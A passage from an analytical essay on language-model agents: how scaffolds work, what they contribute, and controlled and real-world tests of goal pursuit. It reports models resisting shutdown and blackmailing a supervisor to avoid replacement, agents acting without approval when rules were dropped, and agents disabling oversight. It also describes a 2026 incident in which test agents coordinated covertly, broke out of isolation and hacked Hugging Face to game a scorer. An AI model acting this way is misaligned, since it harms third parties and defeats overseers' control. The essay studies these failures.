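1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's goal, a history of the run so far, and descriptions of the available tools.
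2. The model writes its next action as text, such as a command to open a file.
3. The scaffold carries out the action.
4. The scaffold adds the action and its result to the history.
5. If the model has declared the task finished, or the run has reached a limit on time or cost, the scaffold stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define the loop more formally. The state of the run, *s*, includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. One procedure, C, turns the state into a prompt, C(*s*), and the model responds with an action, *a*. A second procedure, U, carries out *a* and produces a result and a new state. A third, T, determines whether to stop. Wang and colleagues treat an agent as a model paired with a harness, so changing either produces a different agent.

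Suppose a user asks for the total of the March expenses in a folder. In the first turn, the model writes a command to list the files, and the scaffold runs it and adds the file names to the history. In the second turn, the model writes a short program to add up the amounts. The program fails because one entry contains a pound sign, and the scaffold adds the error message to the history. In the third turn, the prompt includes that message, and the model writes a new version that removes the sign. The program returns 412.50. In the fourth turn, the model reports the total and marks the task as finished.

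The goal here comes from the user's text. If the user had asked for the largest expense, the same model and scaffold would have looked for that instead. The loop provides persistence, since the work would have ended at the error if the scaffold had not called the model again. The model provides the skill to fix the program, and a weaker one might have kept rerunning the broken program until the budget ran out.

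An agent's persistence can come from ordinary software, though an observer might think the model was determined to continue. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent with a supervising program that restarts it up to ten times in a run if it exits too early or seems to freeze. People who wanted to stop such an agent would have to stop the supervising program as well.

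### An agent made of parts that are not agents

An agent needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, a way to choose plans and the means to act. These can come from separate parts, none of which is an agent.

A company is a familiar example. As a legal entity, it has a purpose, which for a listed company is usually to make money for its shareholders, and it can act by signing contracts and buying or selling property. But it can't think. The board of directors assesses the situation and decides what the company should do, so the board works as a planning oracle, a source of plans for somebody else's goal. Once rules turn the board's decisions into acts of the company, the two together can buy a rival or fight a new law.

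The comparison is imperfect because directors are people with goals of their own. Company law restricts conflicts of interest for this reason, since a director with another motive can distort the company's plans while seeming to serve it. A similar problem could arise in an agent built on a language model. The model might plan for something other than the harmless goal it was given, or it might plan faithfully for a badly written goal.

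In the expenses example, the system got past an obstacle and reached its target, and it would have done so whether or not the model cared about the total. In Soares's behaviourist sense, then, the system wanted the total, at least weakly. Even if language models have no goals, systems built from them can pursue goals. This doesn't show that those goals are unintended or that they persist after the task ends.

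### From early wrappers to the agents of 2026

People began building such loops almost as soon as they had the models. In June 2020, within weeks after OpenAI gave outside programmers access to GPT-3, someone connected the model to a command line and tried to make it work on its own. In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action.

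Two projects popularized language-model agents in spring 2023. AutoGPT gave GPT-4 a goal, web access and files for notes. BabyAGI kept a to-do list, and the model did the first task, then added new tasks and reordered the list. The two systems rarely finished anything difficult. They repeated searches, lost track of the goal, or kept adding tasks without completing the important ones. Early mistakes also stayed in the history, and later steps built on them.

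These agents already had the main parts of the loop, but the models weren't good enough at using it. Developers had trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text and to give answers that people rated highly, so little of its training had rewarded finishing a long task. Models later learned much of this skill through reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Reid and colleagues find that the rapid gains began in late 2024 and are clearest in software engineering, where errors show up quickly. Progress has been slower in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the work.

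By 2026, agents had also gained better ways to continue and divide their work. When the history grows too long for the prompt, a scaffold can have the model summarise the older part and keep the recent part in full. The scaffold can also save notes in files for later runs to read. A scheduler, a type of program used for decades to run routine jobs, can start the agent every morning with the same goal and the latest notes, so the agent can work on one project for months.

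Some agents also start sub-agents, which are further runs of the loop, each with its own prompt and history. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as having a simple main loop that can start sub-agents to search through code or plan the next steps. The report also describes Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds, which uses sub-agents to choose every action. One suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

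### How much the scaffold contributes

If elaborate scaffolds supplied most of an agent's ability, engineers could make a harmless model dangerous by writing better software around it. To test whether elaborate scaffolds help, METR measured the length of the tasks that agents could complete with different ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex.

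METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance. Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because people usually check in on their work, and nobody did during METR's tasks. GPT-5 ended many of its runs in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user.

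In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's success depends on its model and how much on its scaffold. They paired three models with two scaffolds in more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. They estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate questions, then used it with other factors to predict which tasks the agents would complete. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation they could explain, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Both scaffolds were simple, so the result may not hold for an unusually good one.

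In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.65% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the scaffold 0.29%, and the match between the two 0.36%. Nearly all the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. The scaffold could have a large effect on token use, though. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

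Wang and colleagues found a larger role for the harness. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. About a quarter of the variation in scores came from the harness and how well it suited the model. On questions about long patient histories, for example, one of Google's Gemma models scored 49% in one harness and 77% in another. Harnesses usually differed more in how often they got any answer from the model than in how good the answers were, which fits the idea that the loop mainly helps by keeping the model working.

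These results are closer than the percentages make them look. Dan and colleagues counted every success and failure separately, so differences in task difficulty and chance account for most of the variation in their results. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over tasks first. If we leave tasks and chance out of the programming study, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation, and the scaffold and how well it suits the model account for about 20%.

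The balance also depends on which models researchers compare, because the choice between nearly equal models can't explain much of the difference in scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on one programming benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

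Models from different years differ far more. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, the success rate in one scaffold rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Across scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while the range for Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise from METR's good results with ReAct. In tests of simulated customer service, ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models. GPT-4o succeeded on 67% of tasks with another scaffold but only 40% with ReAct. However, each pairing of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, so that difference is four tasks.

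### A scaffold for any task

Stronger models might eventually work out the procedures that engineers now write into scaffolds. Rodionov tested how far this had happened by October 2026. He used one Codex-based agent for visual puzzle games, mazes and command-line tasks, without adapting its code or prompts. In a second version, he changed one instruction, telling the model to stop and report whenever it was unsure instead of continuing until it had finished. No person read the reports. A script only reminded the model of its goal and suggested rereading the task description if necessary.

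For the puzzle games only, Rodionov added two more comparisons. In the game, a player who loses an attempt has to reset the level, and the agent already had this rule in its instructions. One version moved that decision from the model to a script. The other was a specialised agent from an earlier study, which also kept its observations organised by level and attempt and had to maintain a written description of how the game worked. The puzzle scores, in percent, reward both completing levels and using few actions:

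| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Stops and reports | Also resets by script | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The single instruction raised every puzzle score and seven of eight maze scores, but its effect on the command-line tasks was small and mixed. Moving the reset to a script closed between a third and three-fifths of the remaining gap to the specialised agent, although this gave the model no new information. A useful rule in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it well. Practice could even do harm, as GPT-5.5 did worse on the real maze after first solving seven tutorial mazes.

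The specialised agent beat the general one by about 26 points with the weakest setting and by 8 with the strongest. The smaller lead does not necessarily mean that scaffolds are becoming less important, because the general agent was only 10.4 points below the maximum score with the strongest setting. The specialised agent gained about four-fifths of those points, compared with about a third of the points available with the weakest setting. Better scaffolds also used more computation, and Rodionov could not separate the benefit of better organisation from the benefit of more computation.

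*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers whether a model could learn to do without a scaffold what it now does with one. The model might need to be larger, or it might only need more reasoning steps. If models do learn this, they will do some of the work that scaffolds do now, and removing the scaffold will weaken the agent less.

### Persisting and adjusting

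The loop makes the model try again, but the model may not learn from its earlier attempts. Ríos-García and colleagues found that their scientific agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the records they examined. Only 26% of the records showed an agent changing a belief after a test contradicted it. Giving the agents the first steps of a successful run helped with routine work, but on harder problems it helped only when those steps led almost to the answer. Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a successful one, so the agents usually failed after a lot of effort rather than by giving up.

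Agents can also adjust in unwanted ways. Dan and colleagues cut off internet access during their tests so that agents couldn't look up solutions. When some agents then failed to download software their code needed, they made a fake version of it. The loop returned the error and gave them another turn, but the idea of faking the software came from the model. The researchers caught these cases by testing each agent's code again on a clean machine, where the fake files did not exist.

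Because the model supplies a large share of an agent's ability, a company could leave its scaffold and permissions unchanged for two years and still end up with a much more capable agent by installing each new model as it came out. Danger could therefore grow from small additions without the company ever deciding to build a more powerful agent.

### A predictor that stays a predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a powerful AI, called Scientist AI, that doesn't act at all. It would develop theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. They hope it could speed up research and check the actions that other AI systems propose. They expect it not to pick up goals from people, because training would reward it for explaining the world rather than for imitating or pleasing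 them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called the Predictor would be trained. Software first rewrites ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. If somebody says that he will never let anyone switch him off, the software records that he said it, and the Predictor has to explain that fact instead of learning to speak the same way. As in ordinary pre-training, the Predictor is not rewarded for the effects of its predictions on the world.

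Bengio and colleagues also put an upper limit of C × R on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if one in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. They argue that R and C would be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards that coordination, but they haven't measured either.

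A user could still put the Predictor in a loop, as the planning oracle for a master program like Tallinn's. The program would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal, then carry out the action with the highest estimate.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They want any agency to come from a scaffold whose rules people can read and check. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the chance of specified harms, compared with doing nothing. If the increase exceeded a set amount, the system would refuse. The guarantees do not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, or its deliberate misuse.

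Omohundro's argument about self-protection still applies to such an agent. The Predictor would not want to survive, but it might correctly predict that preventing a shutdown would help with the user's goal, and the program might act on that. The harm check might catch this, but it would have to evaluate whole plans as well as single actions, because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 actions independently added a 0.01% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 9.5%. Anyone with their own copy of the Predictor could also remove the check.

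The scaffold makes some choices even when no user runs the model in a loop. For example, publishing a forecast of a petrol shortage can cause one by sending drivers to the pumps, while publishing a forecast of normal supplies can keep supplies normal. Either forecast would come true if published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold makes this choice in Bengio's design, and proposes a fixed mathematical rule that would leave it no discretion.

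Scientist AI would therefore do more to prevent misalignment than to stop people from building agents. If it worked, the planner would have no motive of its own, and people could read the goal in the scaffold and change it. Whether anyone built an agent from it would depend on who had access, and Gwern's economic argument suggests that somebody would want to.

People put GPT-3 and GPT-4 into loops straight away, so they saw clumsy agents before competent ones. If developers instead improved a predictor for years without putting it in a loop, the first person to do so could create a highly capable agent in an afternoon, with no jump in the predictor's own ability.

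## Controlled tests of how language-model agents pursue goals

When an agent pursues the wrong goal in ordinary use, its owner sees one run, with one prompt and one set of permissions, and can only guess at the cause. Researchers in a laboratory can repeat the run hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. They have used such tests to study how hard agents work for an assigned goal, whether they resist being switched off, when they break rules, and whether their failures follow a pattern.

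### How hard agents try

An agent may fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and colleagues separated the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They took the improvement over random behaviour that a model's abilities would allow, and measured how much of it the model achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

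In a hypothetical example, random choices produce a 15 cm tower, the model's skills would allow 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the 3 cm improvement its skills would allow. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error of around 10%. The researchers had separately tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block, so they could simulate the towers it would build if it took the same care in the larger task.

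Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step towards something else. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved when the researchers urged it to "really go for it", but it still fell well short of its full abilities.

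The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Persistence therefore seems to depend partly on the model. But it doesn't simply follow from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at carrying out a given building plan, yet did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan.

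Every goal in these tests came from the prompt, so the tests measure how hard a model works toward a goal it is given, not whether it has goals of its own. The tested models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained models much more on long tasks.

### Resisting shutdown

Omohundro's chess robot protected itself because it could not win games while unplugged. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models also resist being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls their study the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

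Researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through, a message warned it that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

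Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, under which the model complied only if it ran the command straight away. They ran each version about 1,000 times:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
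|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths, and running the command is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown request comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The last row is the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the maths as during it. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion. Without advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. With the warning, it failed less often, but its reasoning raised that possibility in 89% of the failures.

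A member of the Palisade team later said that they and Nanda agreed that the main cause was something like a drive to complete the task, not a general will to survive. They disagree more about how reassuring this is. One critic of the DeepMind study argues that the models behaved as the theory of instrumental goals predicts, avoiding shutdown because it would have kept them from completing their task. An agent could reason this way in every run without any lasting wish to exist.

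One of the study's authors replied that the important question is whether people can override the behaviour with a one-sentence instruction. If people can state limits in plain language and models reliably put those limits first, the author argued, dangerous long-term instrumental goals look much more manageable. The critic doubts that this would scale, because an instruction about shutdown doesn't cover other unwanted actions that would help a model reach its goal and that nobody thought to forbid.

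Both sides can explain why a clear instruction worked. They would expect different results in situations the prompt's writer had not foreseen, but the maths test doesn't include any. Even for shutdown, no failures in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or up to about 30 failures a day for a company that starts 10,000 runs a day.

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions about catastrophe from this work. He argues that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, and that an agent that resists shutdown to finish a maths quiz might still accept it when carrying on would ruin nearly everything it was trying to achieve. He adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. His point about harm seems right, but he gives too little weight to the other two models, which also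 resisted in most runs until someone told them not to.

### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

Unclear instructions explain the results of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) less fully. In the best-known case, which Thorstad summarises, a Claude 4 model could infer from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Huang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 also engaged in corporate espionage when its assigned goal conflicted with the company's direction, even after acknowledging that this was unethical.

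Anthropic's researchers also tried a version without the conflict, in which they gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement system had the same priorities as the current one but performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake. Others distrusted the description of the new system, or stated that self-preservation was critical. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning, or suspicion of the set-up.

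This version removes the assigned goal but keeps the plot, in which a secret affair and a deadline suggest blackmail. A model playing a cornered AI from fiction would therefore behave much like one that valued its own survival. Researchers could tell the two apart by keeping the threat of replacement and varying how strongly the rest of the story suggests blackmail.

### When an agent loses sight of the rules

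Agents can also overstep their authority without any threat or conflict. When a scaffold summarises the history of a long task, the summary records what the agent has done and what remains, but it may leave out what the agent must not do. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such omissions in simulated workplaces.

The researchers varied three conditions separately: whether the task was urgent, whether the summary kept the rules, and whether the software made a forbidden action possible. The agent always had a permitted way to finish the task. Each of five models did six kinds of work five times under each of the eight combinations of conditions, for 1,200 runs in total. The researchers counted a "loss of control" whenever an agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulation. This is a much lower standard than people being unable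 to correct or stop a system.

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9% |
| Rules omitted | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column follow almost by definition, since an agent can't take an action that the software doesn't offer, so the useful comparison is between 9% and 55%. Urgency mattered less, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

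Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of work, all urgent and all with a forbidden action available. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted them, but never when they could still see them. A further 100 runs on four of these kinds of work showed that summarising was not harmful in itself. Agents again broke no rules when the summary kept them, compared with a violation rate of 87% when it left them out.

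For example, one agent had to restore a failing online service. Its summary included the option of going back to an earlier version of the software but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. In all 25 runs, the agent made the change without approval.

These violations show that an apparently minor change to a scaffold can lead the same model, on the same legitimate task, to exceed its authority. They don't require an unintended goal, since a new employee who had never heard of the approval rule might well do the same. The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary summaries omit them.

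The 9% violation rate is harder to dismiss because it represents 28 violations by agents that could still see the rules. The rates for each scenario imply that all 28 occurred in one scenario, where the agent had to recover a research file without contacting an outside service. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 each broke this rule in all ten runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna broke it in eight of ten. The other two models, from Tencent and Zhipu, never broke it. All five had the same instructions and tools, so the difference must come from the models, although a single scenario is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

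### Systematic and random failures

An agent that pursued an unintended goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often language models do. They typically ran a model at least 30 times on each task and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

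If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 9. So does a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's answers average 10, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would look like the first.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and programming. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs of above-median length were still more incoherent than the rest, though about as accurate.

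Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect failures of more capable AI to often resemble industrial accidents, with less of the steady pursuit of a wrong goal that the loss-of-control argument describes.

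This counts against the idea that present models are hidden single-minded optimisers, but incoherence is an imperfect measure of aimlessness. On a programming test that a run either passes or fails, incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that fails one run in ten has an error of 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its incoherence, the share from variance, is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the agent took the same forbidden shortcut in every failed run, so rare but purposeful misbehaviour can look like noise.

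Engineers can also make a model's errors less random. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts and letting models reason for longer each made errors less incoherent. Scaffolds that compare attempts before acting would reduce random failures but leave any consistent error in place. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build such scaffolds, so incoherence may not protect people for long.

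### Lessons from the talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all of the interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's sequences of 16 signs was just a repeated request for an orange.

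In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) see the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They think researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as evidence, and describe models in mental terms without justification. They also want researchers to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do unprompted.

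Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which the prompt told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and stated that nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled an oversight mechanism to reach the original goal. These models were capable of disabling oversight, but they may simply have been taking the instruction literally. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they think the danger deserves to be taken seriously.

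Researchers who run such tests can reasonably defend them as existence proofs. The Palisade team member quoted above considers such proofs useful, though not enough for understanding a model's behaviour. One clear case shows that a behaviour is possible, which safety engineers need to know even if the behaviour is rare. But an existence proof fails if the experimenter supplied the behaviour, as the ape trainers did.

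The criticism that these tests rest on weak theory applies to some more than others. Instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist a shutdown that stops its task but will have no reason to resist once the task is done. The DeepMind team tested both conditions and found that difference. Ying and colleagues also addressed much of the criticism by varying their conditions separately and judging each run by its effects in the simulation instead of by the model's description of its own motives.

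Tests of agent safety also may not measure a common quality. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks cover different risks, including harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data and misaligned goals, so perfect agreement would be surprising. But a good result on one benchmark doesn't show that a model is safe in general.

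### Where unintended aims come from

In most of these experiments, the aim comes from the task or the prompt, and training affects how far a model will go in pursuing it. The aim also comes from the task or prompt in many of the 400 simulated cases that Huang and colleagues used to check their loss-of-control score. In one case, an agent had instructions to keep a secret copy of a dangerous program that it was supposed to delete. In another, the instructions presented shutting down rival programs as an ordinary way to compete for computing power. A model that fails such a case has gone along with a bad suggestion, which is dangerous, but it hasn't developed the aim by itself.

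GPT-5 and Grok 4 behaved differently in the shutdown test even though they received the same prompt, so some of the difference must come from how developers built and trained them. Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B further training aimed at its worst motive scores, such as those for self-preservation and for favouring AI over people. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. When they also told the monitoring system which forms of evasion to expect from the model, the rate fell to 22%. Training can therefore weaken these tendencies, though in this case most of the failures remained.

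The evidence for lasting aims is weaker. The closest is the blackmail that continued when Anthropic's researchers assigned no goal, and they could not determine its cause. A model that shows the same bias in thousands of separate runs has a lasting disposition, but these experiments did not test whether an agent that acquires an unintended aim in one run will keep it in later runs.

Whether unintended aims grow with capability depends on what is compared. The three most capable models resisted shutdown most in Palisade's basic test, but a simple instruction had very different effects on them. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the models' scores for misaligned motives by 18% to 33% and generally improved the abilities needed to act on those motives. But capability alone did not explain the risk among the strongest models, as the contrast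 between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed.

Their combined score predicts failures better, but still loosely. It has a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, so it accounts for about 71% of the variation between them. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the score accounts for only about a third of the variation.

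Greater capability may change what a test can reveal about a model's aims more than it changes the aims. Huang and colleagues gave the models an average score of 0.71 for awareness of their situation, which includes recognising that someone is monitoring them, but only 0.21 for actively sabotaging controls. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as models improve, because a capable system with bad aims may find it useful to behave well.

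## What agents did on real systems in 2026

In July 2026, language-model agents under test attacked computers and people outside their tests. The testers have published what they told the agents and some of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. These cases lack the controls of a laboratory experiment, but the agents acted on real systems, and many were not given a script that encouraged misbehaviour.

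### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It gave the agents no internet access and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal service, and during training in May some agents had begun using that service to leave each other notes. In the first known note, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file.

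According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no solution. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the shared service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages on this improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

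METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran programs on 41 of its servers, took passwords and some private data, and copied four private collections of code.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% of them used the board. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was running without its usual protections against misuse for hacking.

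### What the agents were after

The agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face to get the flags. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate a flag without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

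METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there. It examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
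| Passwords or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are approximate. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its behaviour.

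In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped investigate the break-in and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings support this view of the agent's motive, but they also suggest that agents often knew they were overstepping. Under the test instructions, only the specified flaw counted, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

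Some agents refused, and others rejected particular tactics. For example, one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Such limits rarely stopped the hacking itself. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried to.

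OpenAI had assigned the goal of completing the test, but not of passing it by any available means. It attributes the tendency to seek a pass by any means partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training that produced the research model. The agent's shortcut resembles the earlier example of deleting a failing test, except that it involved breaking through a security barrier.

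Some agents risked or ended their own runs to find out something that might help others, which persistence on an assigned task doesn't explain. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but other agents urged it on, and it reasoned that its own chance of passing was probably near zero. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which agents share a task and earn rewards by helping each other. Agents also collected passwords and access that the group might find useful later. Instrumental convergence predicts the collecting but not the self-sacrifice, since Omohundro's chess robot would not give up its own games so that other robots could win theirs.

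### Whether the attack needed new access or new ability

The agents got internet access, which nobody at OpenAI had given them, by finding flaws that the maker of the shared service didn't know about. This required skill at hacking, but it is less clear whether it required a jump in capability. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, though models of similar scale can differ considerably in capability. One Sol agent also reproduced a central part of the attack after others had found it.

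Some of the agents' ability came from how long they worked and how many worked together. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed to reason more. METR thinks the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. For instance, an agent normally stops before its work is scored, so it can't learn from the scoring. On the board, an agent could leave behind a program that reported on the scorer to the agents still running. A company could therefore make its agents more capable as a group by running more of them or letting them run longer, without training a better model.

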